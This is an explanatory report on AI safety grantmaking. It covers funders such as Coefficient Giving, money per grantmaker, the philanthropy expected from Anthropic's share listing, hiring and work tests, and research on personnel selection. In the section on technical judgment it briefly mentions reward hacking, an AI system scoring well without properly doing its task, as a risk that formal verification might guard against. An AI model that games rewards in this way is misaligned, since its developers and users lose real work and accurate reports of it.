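# Recruiting AI safety grantmakers, and what it costs to take them from research

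## What AI safety grantmakers do and how much money depends on them

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Some of this work happens inside AI companies and government institutes, and much of the rest happens at nonprofits that depend on grants. The donors who fund these grants seldom pick the projects themselves. They rely on grantmakers, who find, investigate, shape and recommend grants. Some funders call them program officers or grant investigators.

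Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Donors gave around $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 career review by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $400 million in 2025. The review's author got that figure directly from Coefficient Giving, which is their former employer and the main funder of 80,000 Hours.

### The main employers

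Coefficient Giving (CG) is the largest AI safety funder by a wide margin. It went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, though CG increasingly advises other donors as well, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* explains. (CG is the primary funder of Transformer, a news publication, too.)

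The other employers are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy runs its own AI program and advises major donors. Astralis Foundation is a newer funder that also serves people who want to give large sums to AI safety. Macroscopic Ventures makes investments as well as grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers assess applications on a rolling basis, both in AI safety and in other causes that affect humanity's long-run future. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers part-time grantmaking work. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) recommends all of these to people who want to become grantmakers. He wrote the essay a few weeks after leaving CG, where he had spent two and a half years on the AI governance and policy team, and shortly before joining Astralis.

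Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks) advertised four levels of the job for the spring 2026 hiring round. At the lowest level, senior program associates investigate funding opportunities and develop new ideas. At the highest, senior program officers are responsible for a whole program area or lead a small team. Starting pay ranged from $151,800 to $319,500.

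### One grant from first contact to renewal

A grant can begin with a suggestion from the funder. While at CG, Hazell noticed that fellowships had a strong record in AI safety, so he proposed that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organization, run one that taught practical policy skills. IAPS staff had already considered the idea, and 80,000 Hours reports that his advice and a CG grant led them to act on it. The case shows how hard it is to tell what a grantmaker caused, since IAPS might have started the fellowship on its own a year later.

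More often, the applicant approaches the funder by answering a request for proposals (RFP), a public notice describing the work the funder wants to pay for. A single RFP can bring in 500 proposed projects. Grantmakers also look for leads at conferences, or read new work in their area and ask the researchers what they would do with a million dollars.

The grantmaker then investigates, a step Coefficient Giving describes as a "focused, practical research project" on whether to fund something and at what level. The grantmaker has to judge how much good the project would do if it went well, and whether the people involved will make it go well. When judging the project, AI safety grantmakers calculate less than their colleagues in some other areas of philanthropy. They rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar past grants, and reserve rough calculations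 for narrower questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or how likely a bill is to pass Congress.

Applicants' own accounts of the people on a project are a weak guide, because applicants have every reason to make them flattering. Grantmakers therefore talk to former close colleagues and to neutral experts who can assess the applicant's output. 80,000 Hours describes a composite of real cases in which an applicant's last project fell apart because the applicant screamed at subordinates. The applicant has since gone through anger-management training and seems to get along with the present team. The grantmaker has no formula for deciding whether to still mark the proposal down or, if the grant goes ahead, how the situation should be monitored.

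At the end of the investigation, the grantmaker compares the proposal with the funding bar, the expected value per dollar below which a funder declines a grant. A project can do some good and still fall below the bar. In CG's global health work, a dollar must help people at least 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. CG does not use this multiplier for AI safety, where grantmakers judge how a proposal compares with other uses of the money.

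Speed matters at this stage because an applicant may have a job offer. Catherine Brewer, an associate program officer at CG, told 80,000 Hours about seed funding for two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab to start an organization. Both had other offers, and she thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if CG had moved more slowly. Another grantmaker said he first looked for the fact that would let him reject an application soonest, so that he had time for strong applicants and didn't keep weak ones waiting for weeks.

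Grantmakers can usually ask for changes to a proposal instead of accepting or rejecting it as written. According to Hazell, they can ask the applicant to spend more on one line of work and less on another, lengthen or shorten the grant period, make a hire the applicant had not thought of, or plan something more ambitious, and they can make the second half of the money conditional on reaching agreed milestones.

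The grantmaker then writes a recommendation, which someone more senior or, at some funders, the donor approves or rejects. Hazell says a grant can look obvious to a specialist who has spent months on one part of the field, but far from obvious to a chief executive with many other responsibilities. The specialist therefore has to explain the grant in terms the executive can follow and argue for it. Donors can also rule out whole categories of work. Good Ventures, for example, has stopped funding some causes that CG had been supporting with Good Ventures' money.

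After paying out a grant, the grantmaker keeps in touch with the grantee, every other week in some cases and once a year in others. When the grant runs out, the grantmaker decides whether to recommend another. 80,000 Hours heard several stories of grantees who had missed the warnings in earlier conversations and were shocked when their funding wasn't renewed.

Repeated renewals can turn a small grant into a large institution. In 2019, CG made a first grant of $250,000 to the program that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains people for AI safety research. The program was then a side project of some students. The first cohort under the MATS name had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff; the program now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. Hazell quotes this history from CG's chief executive, Alexander Berger, so it is a success that the funder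 itself selected. Hazell adds that many of the best examples he knows are too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't work out how often such grants succeed.

### Passive and active grantmaking

Passive grantmaking means evaluating and reshaping proposals that applicants send in. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker decides what project is missing, then finds people to do it and funds them. The grantmaker may write a plan for a new organization and pitch it to possible founders, design a new funding program, or persuade an existing grantee to take on something new, as Hazell did with IAPS.

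Active work takes far more staff time per dollar. A grantmaker renewing support for a large organization with a known record can rely on earlier investigations to grant millions of dollars. To start a new organization, the same person must first form a view of which dangers matter most and who is already working on them, then find a founder, persuade that founder to give up another job, and help the project through its first months. The first grant may still be small, because a new group cannot yet spend much.

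Coefficient Giving (CG) has still been shifting toward active grantmaking. It told applicants in 2026 that its grantmaking was "increasingly proactive", and by then it had paused its AI governance RFP, partly to free staff for active work. Jake Mendel of CG's technical AI safety team has written that he spends most of his time trying to attract better proposals through RFPs and pitches to researchers. Much of the job doesn't involve making grants. Hazell guesses that he spent a third of his time at CG on tasks such as advising grantees, writing strategy memos, making introductions and hiring, though he notes that colleagues may have had very different experiences.

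### How much money each grantmaker directs

The usual estimate of the profession's size comes from Hazell, a well-placed insider. In March 2026 he estimated that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents (FTE) worldwide directly investigated and recommended AI safety grants. Including program leaders, advisers and people in neighboring roles brought the count to perhaps 70 to 90. He called this a low-confidence estimate that had taken him 20 minutes, and a careful count could fall outside either range.

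Coefficient Giving (CG) planned to give about $1 billion in 2026, but sources disagree on what that sum covers. CG said it covers both AI and biosecurity, while 80,000 Hours reports a plan to spend over $1 billion on AI safety alone. Biosecurity's share could be substantial, because CG has a full biosecurity grantmaking team with its own leader and strategy.

Dividing $1 billion by 30 to 60 people gives roughly $17 million to $33 million per person per year. Using the wider count gives $11 million to $14 million. These estimates could be too high, because part of the billion may go to biosecurity, or too low, because the billion leaves out other funders' spending even though the headcount includes their staff. The evidence doesn't support much more precision than $10 million to $30 million, the range Hazell uses when he asks readers to imagine a year in the job.

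CG's own statements about individual grantmakers spread more widely.

| Money per grantmaker | Source | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| More than $10 million a year | Coefficient Giving | Average across its AI and biosecurity teams |
| More than $50 million in the first year | Coefficient Giving | What "many" grantmakers have moved |
| More than $30 million in the first year, plausibly more than $100 million | Luke Muehlhauser of CG, in 80,000 Hours | Forecast for a new AI grantmaker |

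These figures measure different things. The first is an average over people with very different jobs, including those who spend months on a new organization that can use only a little money. It is also a minimum, and probably a cautious one, because at exactly $10 million each, CG would need 100 grantmakers to move $1 billion, which is more than Hazell's widest count of AI safety grantmakers across all funders. Muehlhauser, who leads the AI governance and policy team, forecast what an AI hire would do in a year when the budget was rising steeply. His team alone moved over $140 million in 2025. A newcomer who takes over renewing grants to a few large grantees could move more than $30 million without founding a new organization.

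CG's advertisement also doesn't explain how it credits a grant that several people worked on. If it counts the full grant for each person, the individual totals are inflated. All three figures come from appeals for applicants, whose writers had good reason to choose impressive numbers. 80,000 Hours warns that a junior grantmaker outside CG probably won't move $30 million a year, but adds that even a few million dollars can pay dozens of people for several years.

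### What the Anthropic listing adds

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three routes from that wealth to charity. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which the company matches at up to three shares for one. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their holdings, about $112 billion at the offer price, but these pledges are revocable and not legally binding.

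The news site TechCrunch put the total at about $156 billion, excluding the founders' share. Canelakes recalculated it as $144 billion using the closing price on 23 November. A week later the stock closed at a record $106.45, according to the German market report *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), and the same calculation gives about $175 billion. The total is a poor basis for a staffing plan because it can change by $30 billion in a week.

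It is also unclear how much of this money will go to AI safety. The donors have many other interests, including global health and animal welfare, and Anthropic has announced no timetable for the fund's distributions. Still, 1% of the lower total would be about $1.4 billion, more than the roughly $1 billion that CG's AI and biosecurity teams together expected to give in 2026. Transformer sees a reason to expect some money for AI safety, because Anthropic's staff have many ties to effective altruism, a movement that urges donors to give where each dollar does the most good. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded CG's predecessor, has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review AI companies' safety claims.

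Employees cannot yet sell or give away most of their shares. They could sell 10% at the listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. An Associated Press story published by KSL says many of them can first sell or give away the bulk of their holdings in spring 2027. Under the prospectus schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the largest single release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or on 17 May 2027, 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier. The founders must hold most of their stock until as late as November 2027. Some employees will also give through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement, and that money may take even longer to reach a working organization.

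## The judgment the job needs and where funders look for it

A grantmaker assessing a proposal needs the technical judgment to tell whether the idea could work, the strategic judgment to tell whether the field needs it, and the ability to judge whether the people involved can carry it out. Few candidates are strong in all three, so funders recruit from several professions and sometimes split an investigation between colleagues.

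### Grants that turn on each kind of judgment

Around the end of 2024, Jason Gross asked CG for $10,000 to pay for computing power for an experiment. Jake Mendel's *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) describes how he encouraged Gross and Rajashree Agrawal to plan something larger, then gave them $1 million to start a project in formal software verification. This field uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what its designers specified. Mendel had to judge whether verification could make AI safer. He thought it might, partly as a defense against reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing the task properly.

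Gross and Agrawal went on to found Theorem, which Mendel says was the first startup of its kind to enter the Y Combinator program. They told him they probably wouldn't have aimed so high without his grant. Investors' interest is good evidence that Theorem could become a business, but much weaker evidence that it will reduce risks from AI.

Technical judgment also affects how many grants a funder can make. In a comment on Mendel's post, a CG colleague said they knew much less than Mendel about alignment theory and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The colleague thought that without Mendel, CG would have made fewer and less useful grants in both areas. Mendel had written better descriptions of the research CG wanted, which drew better proposals. He could also assess those proposals faster and felt more comfortable defending them internally.

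In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), Chris Bakerlee of the biosecurity team describes a grant that depended on strategic judgment. ERA, which runs research fellowships, proposed a new program on the overlap between AI and biosecurity because it believed the area was badly short of people. If ERA was wrong, even a well-run fellowship would do little good. Bakerlee tested the assumption, asked colleagues about ERA's record, considered how the program might backfire and suggested changes to its structure. He made the grant just under two months after receiving the proposal.

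In active grantmaking, the grantmaker starts without a proposal to test. Abbey Chaver, who works on AI security at CG, began by listing the security research that seemed most necessary for AI to go well and estimating how many people were working on each part. Since then, she has been trying to fill the largest gaps. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), CG's Luke Muehlhauser names some of the gaps he sees, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialized outside auditors. Each entry on such a list is a claim about the whole field, which a specialist in one part of it may be unable to check.

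Some grants depend almost entirely on the person being funded. Bakerlee once asked a contact whether they had met anyone interesting at a recent event, and the contact mentioned a master's graduate in Europe with expertise CG cared about. After one conversation and a couple of reference checks, Bakerlee recommended several months of full support so the graduate could leave their job and move into biosecurity.

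On larger projects, a funder may worry that the leader has taken on too much. Trevor Levin, a program officer on Muehlhauser's team, talks to the leader to see how deeply they have thought about the details and the ways the project could fail. Early in an investigation, he tries to ask himself what evidence would be most likely to change his mind, then looks for that first. If a proposal seems weak but he doesn't know the area, he may arrange a fifteen-minute call with an expert.

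Grantmakers can rely on other people's technical judgment in this way only up to a point. 80,000 Hours warns that experts often disagree, so the grantmaker still has to decide whom to trust. Judgments about people can also depend on the kind of work they do. The charity's reviewer often heard grantmakers say that an applicant wouldn't "come across well on Capitol Hill", which would be a fatal weakness in the founder of a policy group but doesn't matter for most laboratory researchers.

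### Why a good researcher may struggle

Mendel says that some strong researchers who apply to CG look very good on paper but turn out to have disqualifying weaknesses. He gives no examples, but other accounts of the job suggest what those weaknesses could be.

Researchers usually build their reputations by studying one subject in depth, while grantmakers have to know something about many subjects and accept other people's views on much of the detail. Hazell thinks that anyone who really wants to spend six months on a single research question is probably a poor fit for grantmaking. Grantmakers also constantly compare different kinds of work, such as interpretability research, a training program and a campaign for new legislation. A researcher can become very good at choosing the next interpretability experiment without ever having to make such a comparison.

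Expertise in a subject helps more with judging plans than with judging people. 80,000 Hours suggests looking for candidates who have hired people who then did very well, introduced collaborators who worked well together, or picked successful teams. A researcher who has led a group may have done all of this, but one who has worked mostly alone, or on teams that others put together, has had little chance to find out whether they judge people well.

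A grantmaker's mistakes are also harder to catch than a researcher's. Hazell points out that an organization can review a researcher's work before releasing it, while a busy manager can't quickly check a judgment about a grant. He thinks this makes funders slower to hire grantmakers and to give them full authority.

CG partly solves this problem by pairing people. On large grants, Mendel often works with a generalist, who checks things like whether the organization has a healthy board while he concentrates on the research. A technical specialist at CG therefore doesn't need to know as much about running organizations as someone who makes grants alone at a small fund.

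### The profiles Coefficient Giving advertises

Coefficient Giving looks for quite different people for different jobs. Applicants for generalist roles in its spring 2026 round needed to know the field of catastrophic risks, assess people and organizations sensibly, and reason about probabilities and expected value. Coefficient Giving told them they did not need technical expertise, such as the ability to replicate a technical paper.

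Coefficient Giving set a higher technical bar in late 2025, when it recruited for the team that funds safety research. It sought people who could tell whether a proposal was feasible and new, and who had their own views on which research directions deserved support (*Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*). Published safety research was useful but not essential. Mendel says the team wants people "who could succeed in a research career", which could include people without publications.

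The specialist roles also require knowledge that a generalist would take years to acquire. Coefficient Giving's *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Safety Framework Development and Implementation* describes one such role, which concerns the policies in which AI companies set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, known as safety frameworks.

| Role | What CG looks for | Experience |
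|---|---|---|
| Generalist | Familiarity with catastrophic risks, good judgment, clear communication | Varies with the level; technical expertise not required |
| Technical AI safety | Ability to assess research proposals, independent views on research agendas | About six months of relevant experience at the lowest level, typically five years or more at the highest |
| China | Fluent Mandarin | Strong background in Chinese politics, policy, business, economics or recent history |
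| AI information security | Ability to fund work that protects AI systems from theft and sabotage | Several years of work, according to Muehlhauser |
| US policy | Skill in technical AI governance, coalition-building or political campaigns | Varied backgrounds, with a strong preference for people based in Washington |
| Company safety frameworks | Credibility with senior people at AI companies, technical fluency | At least three years, or five for the senior role |

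Even these categories are flexible. Chaver specializes in information security, but she worked as a product manager before joining CG and has had to learn about areas such as hardware architecture on the job.

In summer 2026, Coefficient Giving (CG) also began hiring for a new US AI policy team. *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* asked for depth in at least one of three areas: technical fluency, coalition-building, or finding the organizations that need to exist and the founders to build them. CG said it wanted the team to cover these areas collectively, so it could hire someone who understands Congress but not machine learning if a colleague has the opposite strengths.

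### Where the candidates come from

Safety research organizations are the obvious source of technical grantmakers. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, Mendel was a research scientist at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, before he joined Coefficient Giving. He says he was a typical researcher who spent most of his time on unusual mathematical theory and worked at random hours. People like him can follow a technical argument and already know many of the researchers who might apply for grants, but most of them don't want to leave research.

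The shortage of such people is not new. When CG was still called Open Philanthropy, Peter Favaloro, who makes technical AI safety grants there, wrote that trouble hiring technical grantmakers had helped hold back its spending. He had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding, so hiring more grantmakers would not have been enough. Hiring from a small field also means that grantmakers may have to assess their former colleagues. Mendel's team, for example, funds Apollo.

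Recent graduates are much easier to attract. Hazell came to CG from graduate school, and he admits he took the job because he was running out of savings and it was the only AI safety job available to him. Levin studied social science as an undergraduate, worked on policy for a nonprofit housing developer, and began a joint degree in law and public policy. He paused the degree to spend a year on AI safety outreach at top universities, and CG hired him near the end of that year. Bakerlee had planned to run an evolutionary biology laboratory, but during his PhD he became worried that others could misuse the techniques he was learning. These people could learn new subjects quickly and were willing to try an unfamiliar career. But most graduates have never managed staff, and they haven't watched enough projects succeed and fail to judge reliably which teams to back.

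People from think tanks and government know how policy gets made. They can tell whether an idea has any chance in Congress and whether a founder will be taken seriously there. CG's AI governance team says it is particularly interested in candidates with this experience, especially in the United States. Some of these candidates will know little about AI safety, and their policy experience varies. A think tank researcher may understand a bill thoroughly but not know how to build a coalition to pass it, which may be why CG now advertises separately for campaign strategists and coalition-builders.

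Chaver brought skills from the technology industry, where she had learned as a product manager to define a problem, work out solutions with technical experts and decide what had to happen first. She had assumed that grantmaking was mostly evaluation and that she had no special talent for it. But CG let her build the job around her strengths, and she now spends most of her effort finding people and starting projects.

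Grantmakers at other foundations have already practiced much of the work. 80,000 Hours thinks someone from a major foundation could be a strong candidate without a formal background in AI safety, as long as they learn the basics. It also recommends experience at government funding agencies and in startup investing. For example, Carl Robichaud ran nuclear security grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade before joining Longview Philanthropy, where his work has centered on risks other than AI. Someone with his experience would know how to investigate an organization and manage a grant, but would need time to learn which AI safety ideas are promising and whose opinions to trust.

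In a comment on Hazell's essay, Peter Slattery suggested looking for people who are good at forecasting, headhunting or explaining their reasoning. Funders could pay them to take part in grantmaking fellowships, then place the best in permanent jobs. A big advantage of forecasters is that anyone can check their past predictions. They also practice the probabilistic reasoning that CG wants. But forecasters answer questions that someone else has set, so a good record doesn't show that they can spot a missing organization or persuade a founder to start it.

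### How much experience a grantmaker needs

In April 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander asked Hazell why funders couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who want to work for effective altruist charities. Hazell replied that CG had little trouble getting such people to apply. He said it was harder to find "relatively senior" people focused on AI safety, with perhaps six or more years of work experience, who could manage others, set strategy and build teams.

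Alexander took this to mean that grantmakers had to be senior. When Muehlhauser appealed for applicants the following month, Alexander argued that CG should state this requirement in its job ads. Otherwise, he wrote, thousands of capable people would work hard on applications that had no chance. He had largely stopped urging suitable friends to answer such appeals.

Muehlhauser replied that he didn't fully agree with Hazell. He said senior and specialist roles do need several years of experience, but generalist jobs often suit people straight out of university or graduate school. He named four such hires from his own team: Levin, Hazell, Catherine Brewer and a colleague called Nick. All four had moved a lot of money and contributed to the team's strategy within 18 months. He added that CG can take on only so many people this early in their careers before it needs more experienced managers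 to supervise them.

Hazell then clarified that he had never thought grantmakers needed to be senior, so he and Muehlhauser disagree less than their first comments suggested. Both accept that some recent graduates can do the job, and both think a lack of managers limits how many of them CG can hire. CG's technical listing fits this view. Its lowest level is open to people with six months to two years of relevant experience, which can include a research master's degree or a mentorship program.

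Muehlhauser's four examples are limited evidence. He chose them because they had done well, and he did not say how many other early-career hires had struggled. The amount of money they moved is also a poor measure of how well they spent it. Jenna Parr, another commenter, noted that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford, which she thought was important for any graduate wondering whether they had a realistic chance. Four people are too few to show whether CG values what those universities select for or their students are simply more likely to meet people who work on AI safety. Hazell says that being bright is not enough, and that many bright, well-meaning applicants lack several of the traits he looks for.

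How much experience a grantmaker needs also depends on the kind of grantmaking. Alexander pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) brings in temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, who may not have six years in AI safety. They investigate for a month or two and direct millions of dollars. Muehlhauser answered that, as far as he knew, SFF makes nearly all its grants in response to applications. He expected most of his own team's new capacity to go into strategy and starting new projects, which require much more context. Someone with modest experience may therefore be ready to assess applications well before they are ready to decide what new organization the field needs.

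### The criticism that hiring is too insular

In 2025, a critic who had run an AI policy advocacy group reviewed the public biographies of AI safety grantmakers at five funders: CG (then Open Philanthropy), Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. A handful had worked at ordinary nonprofits, but the critic found nobody who had made grants at a foundation outside the effective altruism movement. All five funders had declined to support the critic's group, which later closed, so the critic had reason to be dissatisfied. But the critic had also spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services and knew how other funders work.

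Those competitions awarded points for each published criterion. A rehousing program, for example, could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. The critic argued that AI safety funders rely on informal impressions instead, and that their staff, many of whom come from research, may therefore favor research over political advocacy without noticing. Experience won't necessarily correct the bias, because a funder of AI governance may never learn whether a grant made a catastrophe less likely, whereas a malaria funder can see whether infections fall.

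Two grantmakers defended the informal approach. One feared that applicants would game any published target, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. The critic replied that a funder could score the quality of the meetings too, and override the total score when the result was silly. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund claimed that no functional fund had formalized criteria, but the critic pointed to several foundations that publish theirs.

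Neither defense explains why the funders had hired so few people from other foundations. A good reason may be that scoring applications works best when many applicants offer a similar service with measurable results, while an AI safety grantmaker trying to start the first organization of its kind has nothing to compare it with. But foundation staff also have experience beyond scoring, and funders could hire a few of them to test whether it is useful in AI safety grantmaking.

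CG's more recent recruiting addresses only part of the criticism. It has sought political strategists, including people with experience "running or funding" advocacy campaigns, but its AI listings don't otherwise single out experience at other foundations. Personal contacts still matter. Chaver got onto CG's recruitment list after meeting her future manager at a conference, and Bakerlee met his through biosecurity events. CG pays $5,000 to anyone who refers a candidate it hires, which may extend its reach but will mostly bring in people its existing contacts know.

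### The criticism of grantmakers' technical views

A different complaint concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some researchers believe the hardest parts of the problem will appear in systems far more capable than today's, and that experiments on current models may reveal little about them. After three calls with CG staff, one critic commented on Mendel's post that CG could in principle fund the work these researchers favor. The critic thought CG mostly didn't because few of its grantmakers understood the problems in detail, though Mendel was one of the partial exceptions.

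The commenter put some of the blame on the researchers. Most people who talk to CG want money for a particular project, so grantmakers have reason to discount what they hear. Many of the researchers who worry most about the hard problems also can't describe the more experimental approach in terms its supporters would recognize, which makes them less persuasive. The commenter guessed that a single grantmaker with the right understanding could roughly double the amount of money that CG directs really well.

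Mendel's own account supports part of this complaint. He calls CG's strategy for technical grants underdeveloped and says that CG often lacks the expertise to tell good proposals from bad ones in areas it neglects. His team expected to give more than $140 million in 2025, but late that year it had only three grant investigators, too few to know every branch of the field in depth. CG had already seen the need for specialists. In *New roles on my team*, an earlier announcement from Open Philanthropy, the funder sought a grantmaker who specialized in a subfield such as interpretability or alignment theory.

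Better understanding may not change CG's decisions as much as the commenter expects. A grantmaker could understand the arguments about the hard problems and still think that experiments on current models are a better use of the money. The estimate of doubled impact assumes that the new hire would largely agree with the commenter. To help CG find such a person, the commenter sent it a list of about ten candidates, but many did not want to give up research or their other roles entirely.

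## How candidates are tested and what the tests can show

Few applicants for grantmaking jobs have ever made a grant, so funders have to predict their performance from other evidence. In its 2026 announcement, Coefficient Giving warned that the skills behind good grantmaking are hard to predict from résumés alone. It relies heavily on work tests, in which staff set and score sample tasks from the job.

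### From application to offer

For most roles, Coefficient Giving (CG) screens applications, sets one or two paid work tests, holds interviews with several staff members, checks references and then makes an offer. In the spring 2026 round, five teams shared one process. Applicants could name every team they were willing to join, and CG decided on placements near the end.

Staff read every application. Coefficient Giving told applicants that AI might help with the first screening, including by detecting AI-written answers, but that a person would make each decision.

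One applicant rejected at this stage posted CG's email in the comments under Muehlhauser's appeal for grantmakers. CG gave everyone who failed to advance the same general feedback, which listed three areas that had helped others stand out.

The first was prior involvement in AI safety, biosecurity or a nearby field, along with a specific reason for thinking the work important. This tests for context, the working knowledge of a field that people build up over years. A talented newcomer can do little to gain more of it before the deadline.

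Applicants also had to propose projects. CG favored ideas that were plausibly important and neglected, and that funding could advance. Of everything in the email, this comes closest to active grantmaking, but a proposal can't show whether its writer could find a founder and persuade them to leave another job.

The third area was performance on a "brief assignment". CG wanted candidates to match their confidence to the evidence, think in terms of expected value and tradeoffs, and write clearly and concisely. A grantmaker needs these skills to write a recommendation that a busy executive can follow. None of the three areas directly covers the ability to judge people, so CG has to look for that later.

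The work tests that follow are longer. In Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026), recruiting lead Phil Zealley says a test might take a candidate five hours, and grading a full round might take staff a week. For the technical AI safety jobs it advertised in late 2025, Coefficient Giving planned a test of six to eight hours. Applications closed on 24 November, candidates had until early or mid-January to finish the test, and Coefficient Giving hoped to make offers in February.

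Under its old name, Open Philanthropy said that early tests check basic abilities such as writing, while later ones allow a wider range of answers so that candidates can show creativity, judgment and ownership. It also admitted that early versions of its tests were sometimes flawed and caused applicants needless work. It now pays people to try new tests before candidates see them.

CG grades most tests without knowing who took them. Zealley thinks a good result is often more informative than an impressive résumé or a strong interview. Candidates also learn something about the job from the tests, and some withdraw after seeing one because they realize they wouldn't enjoy the work.

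AI has made remote tests harder to interpret. Zealley says large language models make writing harder to assess, and CG is responding with video formats and tests that require judgment in complex situations. The problem is probably worst for short assignments like the one in the 2026 round, because an applicant can ask a model for clear prose and a tidy expected-value calculation. CG sometimes holds a later test partly or fully in person, which makes unauthorized help easier to prevent.

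CG uses interviews to complement the tests. Interviews let staff see how candidates explain themselves and respond to objections, which matters because grantmakers talk constantly with grantees and experts. Reference checks can show how a candidate behaved over months or years of working with other people. They are also the most natural place to look for evidence of how well a candidate judges people, because a former colleague may know how the candidate's hires and collaborators turned out. But candidates usually suggest their own referees, so funders face the same problem as when they check references for a grant.

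### What a three-month trial added

CG once tested candidates for much longer. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes a round with a résumé screen, three remote work tests, an interview and a three-month in-person trial. CG invited 17 people to the trial, and 12 took part. It paid them a salary and promised three months of severance to anyone who didn't get an offer.

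The funder hired five people from the round. One had done so well on the work tests that the funder skipped the trial, and the other four came from the 12 trialists. Staff usually didn't feel they had a good idea of who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted that they could find this out much earlier than four to six weeks in, even for candidates who had passed every earlier stage. Two months of full-time work gives an employer roughly forty times as many hours of work to assess as an eight-hour test.

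The funder was hiring research analysts, and some of the work was new to the organization. Staff had no finished examples to show participants and weren't always clear about how they would judge the results. Grant investigations are more familiar to CG today, so it can probably recognize a good one faster. The trial was also stressful for participants, and Muehlhauser wrote that the funder was unlikely to run another on that scale soon.

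Muehlhauser also had doubts about the work tests. Some came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years, and these seemed fair and reliable but less relevant to the job. The funder had written another test that simulated evaluating a grant. It gave some indication of who would suit the job, but he thought it may have given too much credit to people who already knew certain ideas.

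That possibility makes another of his findings hard to interpret. Of the 58 applicants who did best on the tests, 90% had heard about the job through several sources in the funder's existing networks. People in those networks may have been unusually able, or they may have heard more of the ideas that earned high scores. Blind grading can't separate these explanations, because an applicant's familiarity with the ideas still shows in the answers.

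In *A Conversation on the final day of Inkhaven*, three people at a writing residency discuss the same problem under assumed names. One argues that the funder's trials test whether a candidate can fit into a culture that takes years to learn. He also says a friend earned more from these trials as a student than from his job. Another points out that policy researchers publish their work, while grantmakers keep most of their reasoning in private documents, so an outside candidate has few examples of what the graders consider good.

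These accounts are secondhand, and some of what the speaker calls culture is useful knowledge. A grantmaker who doesn't know which research groups exist will waste a lot of time. It is hard for a funder to separate knowledge that takes years to acquire from habits of writing and reasoning that a new employee could pick up in a month.

### What personnel research finds

Psychologists measure how well a selection test works by its predictive validity, the correlation between people's scores and their later performance on the job. A validity of 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

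For many years, employers relied on a 1998 research summary that put the correlation between several common selection methods and job performance at around 0.5. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that these estimates were considerably too high, mainly because earlier researchers had applied a statistical correction too widely.

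Employers can observe the performance only of people they hire. If they hire only high scorers, the range of scores among their staff is narrow, which makes the test look less useful than it was for the full pool of applicants. Statisticians can correct for this problem, called range restriction. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, who had generally been hired without using the test. The range of scores in those studies was usually not much narrower than among applicants, so a large correction overstated how useful the tests were.

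*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new validity estimates side by side. The last column gives the value that validity should exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
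| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31, later updated to 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The research supports CG's preference for tests that resemble the job. It gives less support to the claim that work tests are generally better than interviews, because that depends on the type of interview. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers against a common standard, predict performance slightly better than work samples on average. Free-flowing conversations predict it much less well.

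Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples don't suit entry-level jobs whose skills people learn after joining. This matters for grantmaking because many of CG's junior hires have never investigated a grant. Asking candidates like them to investigate one may partly measure who has already come across this kind of work, as Muehlhauser worried in 2018.

Blind grading keeps graders from favoring people they know or like, but it doesn't remove group differences in scores. In the research that Sackett and colleagues summarize, the average gap between Black and White test-takers is 0.67 standard deviations on work samples and 0.23 in structured interviews. A funder that wants a more diverse staff has reason to give structured interviews substantial weight.

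The low figure for years of experience is a reason not to treat a long career as evidence of skill. But it has little bearing on whether CG needs experienced managers, because an average across many jobs can't show what one job requires.

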